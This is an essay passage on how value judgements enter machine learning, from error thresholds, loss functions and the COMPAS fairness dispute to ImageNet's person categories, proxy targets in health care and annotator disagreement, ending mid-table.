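If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Suppose 100 patients each have a 20% chance of cancer. Scanning them all produces about 80 false alarms, and scanning none produces about 20 misses. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the hospital should scan none of them, since 80 is more than 20. If a miss is nine times as bad, the 20 misses count as much as 180 false alarms, so the hospital should scan them all.

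Only the ratio between the two harms matters, so nobody has to say how bad a missed cancer is in absolute terms. A threshold also implies a ratio, since a threshold of *t* is right only for someone who thinks a miss is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm. A newspaper that hides comments only when the predicted probability of abuse is above 0.9 is acting as if hiding a harmless comment were nine times as bad as publishing an abusive one, whether or not anyone there thought about it.

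The rule assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that all mistakes of the same kind are equally bad. It doesn't provide a way to decide how bad each kind is. Patients, doctors and insurers may disagree about how many unnecessary scans are as bad as one missed tumour, and more data about tumours won't settle the disagreement.

### Leaving the decision to someone else

The best-known reply came from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who denied in 1956 that scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses at all. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) retells his example of a doctor deciding whether to give a child a polio vaccine and a vet deciding whether to give the same vaccine to a monkey. Both need to know whether the batch is free of active virus, but a mistake would be much worse for the child. A scientist who declared the batch safe would have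 to pick one standard of proof for both. Jeffrey's scientist instead reports the probability that it is safe, and the doctor and the vet each weigh the consequences of a mistake for themselves.

Rudner anticipated this objection. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability has also accepted a hypothesis, that the probability is correct, and that this could be a serious mistake too. Jeffrey's defenders reply that being 80% confident of something is a state of mind and doesn't involve accepting anything. That seems right for a single calculation with everything else fixed. But, as Daniel Steel argued in 2015, a scientist can calculate a probability only after accepting some data, background knowledge and a statistical model, any of which may be wrong in ways that hurt people.

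Philosophers disagree about how much this matters in practice, even for very complicated models. Eric Winsberg argued in 2012 that climate modellers often choose between methods that carry different balances of risk, so social values influence even their estimates of uncertainty. Wendy Parker replied that he exaggerated the influence. Margaret Morrison accepted that the estimates have subjective elements but thought producing them was still an epistemic exercise.

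Jeffrey's proposal fits some machine learning models rather well. Johnson's example is COMPAS, the program for predicting reoffending. Its developer's guide for practitioners describes five steps, from assessment to evaluating the results, and the program is used only in the first. The people handling the case interpret the score and make the plan. One judge might use the score to set bail and another to decide who gets help staying out of trouble, and these uses need different thresholds, just as the child and the monkey did. Johnson also grants that a computer may come closer than a person to the ideal reasoner Jeffrey had in mind.

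If a model only outputs scores, its designers can leave the threshold to the people who use it, and often they should. The rest of the design still involves values. A score can accurately predict the wrong thing, as when a hospital predicts patients' medical spending but wants to know their medical need. People may also treat a score as a decision. Johnson cites research in which risk scores swayed judges' rulings, often increasing disparities in sentencing. She also points out that most machine learning programs do more than report scores. A newspaper, for example, buys a comment filter to avoid having a person review every comment, so someone has to set the threshold in advance.

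### Costs inside the loss function

Karaca argues that the costs of errors can enter even earlier, during training. His example is a bank sorting credit applicants into low and high risk. The model computes a weighted sum of facts such as income and savings, as the simple comment filter did with words, and accepts applicants who score above a threshold. Training adjusts both the weights and the threshold to reduce the loss on past cases.

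That loss depends on how the bank weighs two possible mistakes, turning away a customer who would have repaid and lending to one who won't. A bank keen to take risks will mind the first more, and a cautious bank the second. If the designers build these preferences into the loss function, the two banks will end up with different models from the same records. If they don't, training minimises the number of mistakes, which treats both kinds as equally bad. Karaca concludes that designers have to make value judgements to build such a model, because the data alone don't determine it.

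When a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who would have repaid, the applicant is also harmed, and that harm doesn't appear in the bank's accounts. Whether the bank should count it is a moral question as well as a commercial one, and in some places a legal one.

Karaca's credit model outputs "accept" or "reject" with no probability attached, so nobody can apply different costs to its answers later. With a model that outputs probabilities, the costs can go in at either stage. Suppose the designer of the comment filter makes errors on abusive comments count five times as much during training, and the true probability that a certain comment is abusive is 0.2. A sufficiently flexible model with enough data will then output

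(5 × 0.2) / (5 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.56.

An editor who reads this as a 56% chance of abuse will greatly overestimate the probability. But a filter that hides everything scored above 0.5 will hide exactly the comments whose true probability of abuse is above 1/6, which is the threshold the rule gives when a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm. The newspaper could have hidden the same comments by training the model with equal weights and then setting the threshold to 1/6.

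This somewhat weakens Karaca's argument, since designers who train with equal weights can leave the choice of costs to others. But the two methods match exactly only in the ideal case. A simple model can't be right about everything. The costs used in training affect which cases it gets wrong, and changing the threshold later can't recover a pattern the model never learned.

The same problem comes up when a team tests the finished model for accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct. If 10 people out of 1,000 have a cancer, a model that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate but misses every case. Karaca therefore considers accuracy the wrong measure when one outcome is rare or one mistake is worse than the other.

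### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a program that judges in several parts of the United States used when deciding on bail, sentences and parole. Its reporters compared more than 7,000 scores with records of who was arrested again within two years. As Johnson recounts, they found that the program wrongly labeled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. It made the opposite mistake, giving a low score to someone who later reoffended, more often with white defendants.

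The developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), replied that July in a paper by its researchers William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, who defended the program by a standard they called predictive parity. Among defendants COMPAS labelled high risk, about the same share of black and white defendants went on to reoffend, so the label meant the same thing for both groups.

The two sides grouped the same defendants differently. ProPublica looked at the people who did not reoffend and calculated the share with high scores, which is the false positive rate (FPR). Its counterpart, the false negative rate (FNR), is the share with low scores among people who did reoffend. Northpointe looked at the people with high scores and calculated the share who reoffended, which is the positive predictive value (PPV).

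These three numbers are tied together by the base rate *p*, the share of a group that reoffends. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the program correctly flags *pN* × (1 − FNR) of them. Since the correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, the number of wrong flags is the number of correct ones multiplied by (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

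FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose two groups have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and the program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 for both. The false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.65, or about 43%, in the first group and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.65, or about 19%, in the second. The table shows the same calculation with 1,200 people in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
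| Reoffend | 600 | 360 |
| Do not reoffend | 600 | 840 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 390 | 234 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 260 | 156 |
| PPV | 60% | 60% |
| FNR | 35% | 35% |
| FPR | 43% | 19% |

In this example, nobody has treated the groups differently, and the program catches the same share of reoffenders in both. Yet people who will never reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 19% while keeping the PPV at 60%, the program would have to flag far fewer people in that group, and it would then miss about 72% of its reoffenders.

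Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2016 that the standards conflict in this way, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores. When base rates differ, a useful program can match all three numbers across groups only if its flags are never wrong. Black defendants in the COMPAS data were rearrested at a higher rate, so a program that met Northpointe's standard was very likely to fail ProPublica's.

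Replacing the program with a person wouldn't help, because the proof is about the numbers and applies to anyone who sorts people into high and low risk. In *Using Algorithms to Address Trade-Offs Inherent in Predicting Recidivism*, Skeem and Lowenkamp use a matched sample of 67,784 black and white people under federal supervision to argue that the trade-offs are inherent in predicting who will reoffend, whether a person or a program makes the prediction.

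### Whether one standard is simply better

The proof shows that a system can't satisfy every fairness measure, but it doesn't show which one to give up. *On Predicting Recidivism* (Biddle, 2020) argues that machine learning systems are value-laden in much the same way as human decisions, because building them involves trade-offs that can't be made neutrally. Predictive parity suits a judge who wants "high risk" to mean the same thing for every defendant. A defendant who isn't going to reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate, and a future victim has more reason to care about the false negative rate.

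Johnson thinks both sides of the dispute make the argument from inductive risk. People who want equal false positive rates think that wrongly flagging black defendants does so much harm that the program should need stronger evidence before flagging them. Johnson cites the philosopher Clinton Castro, who wrote that American criminal justice already burdens black people disproportionately. Defenders of risk scores reply that judges without them would probably make more biased decisions.

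The threshold rule can be used to argue that one of these standards is simply correct. If the probabilities are accurate, and a given kind of mistake does the same harm whoever suffers it, a single threshold for everyone minimizes total harm. With separate thresholds, a court would detain some people while releasing others who were more dangerous. Under a single threshold, the group with the higher base rate will usually have a higher rate of false positives among its harmless members, but on this view that is a result of arithmetic and not an injustice.

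I would be wrong to treat unequal error rates as proof of a badly built program.

The argument shows that a fair process can produce such rates. But it assumes that a mistake does the same harm whoever suffers it, which Castro denies. If the two mistakes are equally bad for most defendants, the threshold for them is 0.5. If a wrongful flag does one and a half times as much harm to a black defendant, the same rule gives a threshold of 0.6 for him, and the choice between these two views of the harm can't be settled mathematically.

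It can rule out some bad ways of meeting a standard. Suppose a program gives everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B a score of 0.3. The scores are accurate for each group as a whole, but a threshold of 0.4 flags all of group A and none of group B. A court could also equalize false positive rates without helping anyone in group A, by flagging another 208 harmless members of group B to raise that group's rate to 43%.

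A standard can also suit one purpose better than another. If a high score leads to jail, someone may lose their job or home because of a false positive. If it leads to an offer of housing or drug treatment, a false positive gives someone help they didn't strictly need, and the people the program missed have the most reason to complain.

A standard that suits one pair of groups does not always suit another. In 2019 James Johndrow and Kristian Lum published a method that gives black and white defendants the same distribution of predicted risk. They chose this standard because arrest records are a biased measure of who commits crimes, and they left policymakers and ethicists to judge the choice. Johnson doubts that the same standard would make sense for men and women, since women commit fewer crimes overall. ProPublica found a different problem with COMPAS: women were 19.4% more likely than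 comparable men to get a higher score.

Biddle also examines *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about the use of COMPAS in sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the scores, as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. This is close to Jeffrey's division of labour, since the program supplies a probability and the judge decides. But Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret, so neither the judge nor the defendant could check which trade-offs its designers had made.

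### What researchers reward

A hospital or a court can decide for itself how much each error counts, but it usually builds on methods that researchers developed earlier for their own reasons. To study those reasons, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, examined the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every quality that the writers presented as desirable. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences and identified 59 such values.

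Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight papers did not mention any need in society, and only four made a rigorous case that their work would meet one. Two mentioned that the work might do harm, and one of those discussed it. Over the same decade, the share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% to 55%.

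Labelling the papers took judgement. Pairs of annotators double-checked 40% of the papers and agreed on 87% of their decisions about individual sentences. After correcting for chance, Birhane and colleagues found only moderate agreement about which values a paper contained, but substantial agreement on the questions about social need and harm. They chose influential papers rather than a representative sample, and all of the papers predate 2020, when NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the broader impact of their work.

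This study also uses "value" broadly, to mean any quality that people want in research, so a high score for performance is not in itself a political finding. Birhane and colleagues also argue that researchers define performance, efficiency and the other leading values in ways that tend to concentrate power. This interpretation of the texts needs more support than the counts can give. The counts do show that researchers could become very successful without explaining whom their work would help or hurt.

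Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, extended the work to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They used word lists to detect ten values, including fairness and benefit to society. Computer vision papers stressed performance, generalisation and novelty, while operating systems papers stressed efficiency and performance. In the fields closest to AI, seven of the ten values became more common over the decade. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that researchers now state their values more clearly, which they could do without adopting new ones.

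Birhane and colleagues had warned against automatic methods because, in their tests, these favoured obvious values and missed subtler ones. Jiang and colleagues' word lists matched human labels fairly well, scoring between 0.71 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Abstracts also advertise papers, so the results show what researchers expect their readers to admire. *Research Borderlands* (2025), a study of how writing differs between research communities, has since used the same ten values to compare how papers present their work.

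The qualities readers admire can change quickly. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) examines how deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, came to dominate the field. The usual account begins with ImageNet, a competition to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012 the only deep learning entry had an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's, and by 2014 nearly every team was using the method.

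Dotan and Milli ask why this result mattered so much, even though a deep learning team in Switzerland had won four other image competitions in the previous 16 months. They attribute it partly to the size of ImageNet, which had 1,000 categories and nearly 1.5 million images. An older contest, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images in 2010. Deep learning does best with a lot of data and computing power, and after 2012 researchers increasingly tested methods under those conditions. Companies then built chips and software for deep learning, which made it even more attractive.

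Other methods would have looked better against deep learning if researchers had asked which did best with a small dataset or a fixed amount of electricity. Dotan and Milli argue that ignoring these limits favours large companies over poorer laboratories and puts pressure on privacy and the environment. Deep learning's later success with language, and with the kinds of reasoning that Dotan and Milli still listed among its weaknesses in 2020, shows that the researchers who backed it were right about what it could do, but not that they were right to leave the data and electricity it needed out of the comparison.

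Researchers evaluate machine learning systems with benchmarks, which combine test data with a way of grading the answers. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) compare benchmarks to IQ tests in *Making Intelligence*. Calling someone intelligent both describes and praises them, so anyone who designs an intelligence test has to decide which abilities deserve the praise. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed the first IQ test in 1905 to find schoolchildren who had difficulty learning, and that purpose influenced what they tested.

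Psychologists have tried to avoid such judgements by defining general intelligence statistically, as whatever best explains why people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that somebody still has to choose the tasks and decide what makes a test valid. A test might have to predict things that people care about, such as success at school, or match what people can do outside the test room, and it can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

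They argue that machine learning benchmarks involve the same choices, and that a popular benchmark and the methods that do well on it can reinforce each other, as happened with ImageNet. If a leaderboard ranks models by accuracy, every mistake counts equally. Competing teams have good reason to build models that suit that weighting, and a hospital that adapts one of the models for cancer screening will have to work out how much each kind of mistake should count.

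## Categories and targets: deciding what the model is asked to predict

A bank can't compare the costs of two mistakes until it has decided what counts as a mistake, and that depends on what its model is meant to predict. A model's target variable is the quantity or category it learns to predict. When the target is a category, the designers also need a classification scheme, which is a list of the possible categories and a rule for what belongs in each. Often they can't measure what they want to know, so they use a proxy, which is something they can measure instead. If the newspaper's comment filter predicts readers' reports, for example, those reports are a proxy for abuse.

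These choices limit the model before anyone has labelled an example. A typical classifier computes a score *s* for each of the *K* categories on its list and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

p_k = e^(s_k) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_K)).

A softmax classifier divides a total probability of 1 among the categories on its list. If it can only answer "apple" or "orange", and a picture of a pear scores 2 for apple and 0 for orange, it will report an 88% chance that the pear is an apple. The designers could add an "other" category, but then pears, plums and tennis balls would all get the same label. Accuracy is also limited when the target is a proxy. If a comment filter uses readers' reports as a proxy for abuse, more data will make it better at predicting reports, but won't remove the difference between reported and abusive comments.

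Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argued in *Sorting Things Out* (1999) that designing a classification system means "deciding what will be visible and invisible". Whatever doesn't fit ends up in a leftover category or disappears from the records. *Unsupervised by any other name* (Bechmann and Bowker, 2019) gives the examples of left-handed people and people with allergies, whom computer systems often overlook. Leaving out a category can also hide unfair treatment. A company that keeps no record of its customers' race can't check whether its model makes more mistakes about one race than another.

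### Categories in "unsupervised" learning

Unsupervised methods need no labels. A topic model, for example, finds groups of words that tend to occur together in a collection of texts. It might put "goal" and "referee" in one group and "ballot" and "senator" in another, although nobody has labeled any of the texts as sport or politics. The categories seem to come from the data alone.

Bechmann and Bowker used a topic model to find out what people saw in their Facebook news feeds, and noted each point where a person had to make a decision. Someone had to choose the number of topics, and a small number favours common subjects over marginal ones. Someone also had to clean the text, deciding which parts carried no meaning and could be removed. The model produced only groups of words, so the researchers had to interpret and name each group. They concluded that a seemingly unsupervised model becomes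 "extremely supervised" in use.

Their second experiment used labels. They trained a network to guess from an ordinary picture, not a portrait, whether a man or a woman had uploaded it. The network had only those two possible answers. If a man posted the kind of picture that women usually post and the network answered "woman", that would count as an error.

Both experiments are illustrations from a single laboratory, and neither measures how much the researchers' decisions changed the results. The texts also limit what a topic model can find, since no choice of settings will produce a football topic from texts that never mention football. But a person still chooses among the many different sets of topics that the same texts can support.

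### The people in ImageNet

The categories in the ImageNet competition came from a much larger collection of about 14 million images in 21,841 categories. Of those categories, 2,832 were kinds of people.

The list came from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began compiling by hand in 1985. It groups synonyms together and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, in which a coffee table is a kind of table. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) explains how ImageNet's creators turned WordNet into a collection of pictures in 2009. They entered its nouns into image search engines and showed the results to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who clicked on every picture that contained the thing named. For "philanthropist", the workers had to say whether each picture showed one, but they weren't asked whether a picture could show that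 someone is a philanthropist.

A database of English such as WordNet should include the word "philanthropist", as well as insults, because people use them. Problems arose when ImageNet used the same words as categories for photographs. ImageNet's creators had removed the entries that WordNet marked as offensive, but many other offensive ones remained.

*Excavating AI*, published in September 2019 by the media scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen, describes how ImageNet labelled photographs of people. A child in sunglasses was labelled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person", and a young man drinking beer was labelled an alcoholic. Some labels were racist slurs, and the hierarchy placed bisexual people under "sensualist". ImageNet also had separate categories for assistant professors and associate professors, although a person's face doesn't show their academic rank.

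Crawford and Paglen trained a model on only ImageNet's person categories and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where people could upload a photograph and see how the model labeled them. The project showed that this classification scheme could give people insulting labels, but not that commercial products did so, because most researchers used only the 1,000 categories from the ImageNet competition. Only three of those are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

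ImageNet's maintainers had started reviewing the person categories in September 2018, a year before the essay appeared. They removed categories in two steps.

| Step | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Person categories at the start | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Removed because the label was offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Removed because the category was hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
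| Kept | 158 | 133,697 |

In the first step, twelve graduate students flagged labels that were offensive in themselves, such as slurs, and labels that might offend if misapplied, such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist". In the second, crowdworkers rated how easily each remaining word brought an image to mind, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the maintainers kept only categories that scored at least 4. ImageNet's March 2021 notice gives the number removed as 2,702, but the updated collection has 2,674 fewer categories than the old one, which matches the table.

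In the second step, the maintainers wanted to know whether a photograph could show that someone belonged to a category, and as a proxy they measured whether people could imagine an example. "Daughter" got a perfect 5, although a photograph can show that a woman is a daughter only by showing that she is female. Yang and colleagues noticed this and suggested that raters might have been thinking of their own daughters.

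They had good reason to want such a test, because when a category is hard to identify by sight, search engines return the most distinctive pictures, which are also the ones annotators can agree on. Most of ImageNet's pictures of Bahamians showed people in traditional costumes, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions, so a model trained on those pictures would learn to recognise the costume.

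### Criticism of the cleanup and of the critics

Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removals, but told The Art Newspaper (2019) that they doubted how far "technical de-biasing" could resolve the deeper problems. Crawford later examined the 158 surviving categories with Alexandra Sasha Luccioni in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (2024). The categories included "friend" and "stranger", which depend on who is looking. All the pictures of rappers showed Black men. Luccioni and Crawford call classifying people this way "automated essentialism", meaning that it treats a person's identity as something fixed that a machine can read from a picture.

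The objection is convincing for "stranger" and for family relationships, but weaker for "skier", which can describe what someone is visibly doing without implying anything about who they are. Luccioni and Crawford also complain that the maintainers never defined "safe". But Yang and colleagues had said that "safe" meant only that a label wasn't offensive in itself, and that applying it to a photograph might still be wrong.

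Crawford and Paglen made mistakes too. Their first example was JAFFE, a set of photographs of ten Japanese women making facial expressions, which they said was meant to help machines recognise emotions. Michael Lyons, one of its creators, disputed this in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020). He explains that his team took the photographs in 1996 to test a theory of how people perceive facial expressions, and that other researchers only later used them to train software. He also objected that the essay grouped laboratory photographs, taken with the women's consent, with pictures scraped from the web, and that Crawford and Paglen had exhibited the women's faces without asking them. He repeated the charges in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021) and accused Crawford and Paglen of attacking straw men.

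Lyons was defending his own work, but he is in a good position to know why he did it, and the original JAFFE article did not involve training a classifier. His criticism does not undermine the findings about ImageNet, whose labels he himself calls demeaning. It does show that a dataset's categories are poor evidence of its creators' purpose. But once engineers train a program on JAFFE to recognise anger, it matters a great deal whether a posed scowl shows that someone is angry, whatever the photographers intended.

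### A list of five races

Race is harder to deal with than "loser", because there can be good reasons for recording it. Crawford and Paglen describe UTKFace, a collection of more than 20,000 faces, each coded as white, Black, Asian, Indian or "others". A person with a Black mother and an Indian father must be given one of these codes, and a model trained on the collection will place everyone in one of the five groups. Crawford and Paglen compare the scheme to apartheid South Africa's, which had four groups. Officials there reclassified many people, some several times. A wrong code in a research dataset does far less damage, but the reclassifications show how unstable such categories are even when a government enforces them.

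Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by having annotators record skin colour as light, medium or dark. Skin colour is much easier to see in a photograph than race. But it is only a proxy for race, and people also face discrimination because of their names, accents or families. Another solution is to ask the people in the pictures. Luccioni and Crawford mention Casual Conversations, a dataset whose creators paid the participants and let them state their own age and gender. Nobody could do that for millions of photographs from search engines.

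### Spending in place of need

Many American health systems use software to choose which patients with complicated illnesses will get extra care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used program. It was meant to find the patients who would need the most care, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* uses this case to illustrate "label bias", the use of a biased proxy in place of the ideal target.

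Cost is a convenient proxy for illness because sicker patients generally cost more, and *Digital health promotion* points out that financial data are easier to obtain. But spending also depends on whether people can get treatment. Black patients in the United States have had worse access to care, so less was spent on them than on equally sick white patients. The program therefore gave them the same scores as white patients who were less sick.

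Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict what each patient's care will cost, and offers extra help to anyone with predicted costs of at least $9,000. Patients in group A receive all the care they need, while patients in group B receive 60% of it. A patient in group A qualifies by needing $9,000 worth of care, but a patient in group B has to need $15,000 worth, since 60% of $15,000 is $9,000. Even if more training data let the model predict every bill to the dollar, the hospital would still pass over people in group B who are sicker than people it selects from group A.

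Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, a figure that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites. The estimate indicates the size of the gap, not the measured effect of retraining the program on a new target. The researchers later developed a corrected version, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that its predictions were much fairer and more accurate. The original study covered one program at one academic medical centre, so the gap may differ elsewhere.

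A better target made the program both fairer and more accurate, because the old target was the wrong thing to predict. In the COMPAS dispute, by contrast, improving one measure of fairness meant giving up another.

Choosing the better target still takes judgement. A hospital could predict how many chronic illnesses a patient will have, but an illness gets into the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who rarely see a doctor would look healthier than they are. The hospital could instead predict which patients would benefit most from extra care, who may not be the sickest. It can't determine from medical records alone which of these groups should come first.

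### People who know their category

The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that some classifications, which he called "interactive", change the people they describe. A protein stays the same whatever biologists call it, but a person who learns that a school or a doctor has put her in a category may come to fit the description or resist it. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) quotes Hacking as writing that such classifications "change the ways in which individuals experience themselves".

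People can also get a category changed. The US Library of Congress used to file books on gay subjects under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes". Crawford and Paglen recount that a group within the American Library Association campaigned against this category until the library dropped it in 1972.

People need to know what category they have been put in before they can organise against it. Farrell and Fourcade use American lending as an example. Until the 1970s, lenders routinely judged applicants by sex, race or neighbourhood. Anyone could see on a map which districts lenders avoided, and residents could organise against it. Lenders now score individuals, sometimes using clues as faint as how much charge an applicant usually keeps in their phone. People with low batteries don't know that they are a group, so they are unlikely to organise.

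A lender has a reason to keep such a clue secret, because applicants who knew about it would charge their phones and the clue would stop working. But secrecy also prevents applicants from objecting that a flat battery is a poor reason to refuse someone a loan. The feedback Hacking describes is a problem for the designers too, because their data describe people as they were before the model began sorting them, and the categories may become out of date.

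### Can a category simply be true?

One could object that this exaggerates, because some categories pick out real differences, and a model that learns them has learned a fact about the world and no politics. Probably the best example is AlphaFold, which Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) describe in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*. AlphaFold, whose developers won a Nobel Prize in 2024, predicts the shapes of proteins, which don't depend on who paid for the research. It was trained on a databank to which more than 50,000 structural biologists have contributed since 1971.

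Engelmann and Nissenbaum contrast this with programs that supposedly detect people's political orientation from their social media profiles. The developers collect profiles of users who have declared themselves Democrats or Republicans, and the model sorts everyone else by which group's profiles theirs more closely resemble. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call this "conceptual overfitting", because it forces a complicated idea to fit whatever data are available.

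The objection is right about proteins. Crawford and Paglen go too far when they write that all taxonomies are political, at least if this means that every taxonomy needs a moral or political justification. Separating apples from oranges in a packing plant doesn't need one. Their best examples also depend on there being facts to get wrong. Identifying assistant professors by their faces is absurd because some people really are assistant professors and their faces don't show it.

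But a category can be accurate and still be a bad choice. Whether a child's parents are alive is a fact, and a charity might have good reasons to keep a register of orphans. It would need very different reasons to build a program that tries to pick orphans out of a crowd. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about swimmers, whom a program might reasonably label to keep them safe. The bills in the health case were real, and predicting them might have been fine for planning a budget, but the harm came from using them to decide who got help.

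Someone who defends a category by showing that it is accurate still has to explain why they chose it over other accurate categories and what they will use it for.

A model may also learn something other than the category on its label. The supposed detector of criminals, for example, probably learned to detect smiles. Yang and colleagues trained a network to tell apart 143 of the person categories. It correctly classified 89% of the pictures labelled "ancient", which means a person who lived in ancient times. Many of those pictures showed ancient objects and no people, which made them easy to tell from photographs of people.

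### How dataset creators decide

The people who made a dataset can sometimes explain choices that its documentation leaves out. For *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 dataset creators in 2022, most of them at universities and non-profit organisations. The creators often mentioned shortages of time and money. The creator of the IKEA Assembly dataset had wanted equal numbers of men and women, but the team had already collected data with too many men and couldn't spare any of it.

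Several dataset creators had adopted other people's decisions. The team behind C4, a large collection of web text made at Google, wanted to remove pornography without defining it. They used a public list of obscene words unchanged, because editing it would have meant "putting our own beliefs" into the dataset. But the choice of what to remove still depended on the beliefs of whoever wrote the list. The filter removed a disproportionate amount of health information for LGBTQ readers and of writing in minority dialects of English. One of the creators later called it "boneheaded". ImageNet's creators had similarly taken their categories from WordNet.

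Another creator had reused datasets without checking them for bias, because they had already been published. Documenting a dataset's faults can also hurt a paper's chances of being accepted. One creator said reviewers copy the limitations listed in a paper into their reasons for rejecting it.

Orr and Crawford interviewed eighteen dataset creators, some of them found through personal contacts, so the interviews can't show how common these practices are. Employees of private companies were mostly reluctant to talk, so the interviews reveal least about the datasets behind commercial models. Still, the creators had little to gain by describing their own shortcuts, which makes their accounts fairly believable.

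*Bringing the People Back In* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying such decisions systematically by tracing the history of influential datasets. The aim was to learn how dataset creators justify their choices, what conditions they work under, how some datasets become standard, and what habits researchers follow when they collect and label data. Denton and colleagues compared an established dataset to infrastructure, which people stop noticing once it works, a process Bowker and Star called "naturalization". They hoped that recovering the history would help other people challenge the choices.

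If a list of categories was first used for a different purpose, that is a good reason to check whether it suits the new one. But its history alone is not enough to show that a category is wrong. WordNet also supplied ImageNet's categories for dogs and fungi, and few people have complained about the politics of those.

Correcting a dataset leaves existing copies unchanged. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 image models in a popular software library, 20 of them newer than the cleaned ImageNet. Only one of the 65 was trained on the cleaned version. Another 38 were trained on Google's or Microsoft's versions of the old collection, which still contained the discarded categories.

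## Annotators, their instructions and their disagreements

Once designers have chosen the categories, annotators apply them to thousands of examples. Machine learning researchers treat the resulting labels as the correct answers when they train and test a model, so they call them the ground truth, a term that makes the labels sound like facts. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes ground truth as a product of human consensus, in which experts and developers decide what a label means and pass their definition on to annotators.

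Annotators may label a comment "offensive" because they take offence at it, or because it fits the definition they are following, even though they think it harmless. If they disagree with each other, the label depends on how the requester combines their answers.

### Mistakes and reasonable disagreements

Annotators sometimes misread a comment, miss a reference or click the wrong button, and most would change their answer if someone pointed out the mistake. A disagreement is reasonable if it remains after everyone has read the comment carefully, understood the instructions and learned the relevant facts. For example, two careful readers can disagree about whether a joke about a religion is offensive.

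A requester can separate mistakes from real disagreement by asking the same annotators the same questions again some weeks later. If many of them change their answers, much of the variation was carelessness or indecision, but if they repeat their answers, they probably disagree.

Some annotation tasks leave more room for disagreement than others. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) reports Americans' answers to reading-comprehension questions, which it treats as objective, and their ratings of offensiveness and politeness, which it treats as subjective. It describes disagreement as a natural part of any annotation task.

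Annotators often disagree. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. When they reduced the ratings to "toxic" and "not toxic", two annotators of the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time.

A classifier can score very well if its evaluation ignores these disagreements. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work on a measure that gives 1 to a classifier that ranks every toxic comment above every harmless one, and 0.5 to one that guesses at random. On this measure, a toxicity classifier scored 0.95 against the combined labels, but 0.73 when the researchers also accounted for annotators outside the majority.

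### What a majority vote leaves out

Suppose 30% of a newspaper's annotators would find a certain comment offensive. The newspaper picks five annotators at random and takes a majority vote, so at least three of the five must find the comment offensive. The probability of this is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.163.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five of the five annotators find the comment offensive. The comment gets the label "offensive" only about 16% of the time, although nearly a third of annotators would object to it. With eleven annotators instead of five, this drops to 8%. With more votes, the label matches the majority's opinion more reliably, and the minority's opinion disappears from the data.

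The label also depends on who the annotators are. Suppose a fifth of them belong to a religious minority that the comment mocks. If 70% of that group and 20% of the other annotators find the comment offensive, then 30% of all annotators do.

| Where the five annotators come from | Share who find the comment offensive | Chance of the label "offensive" |
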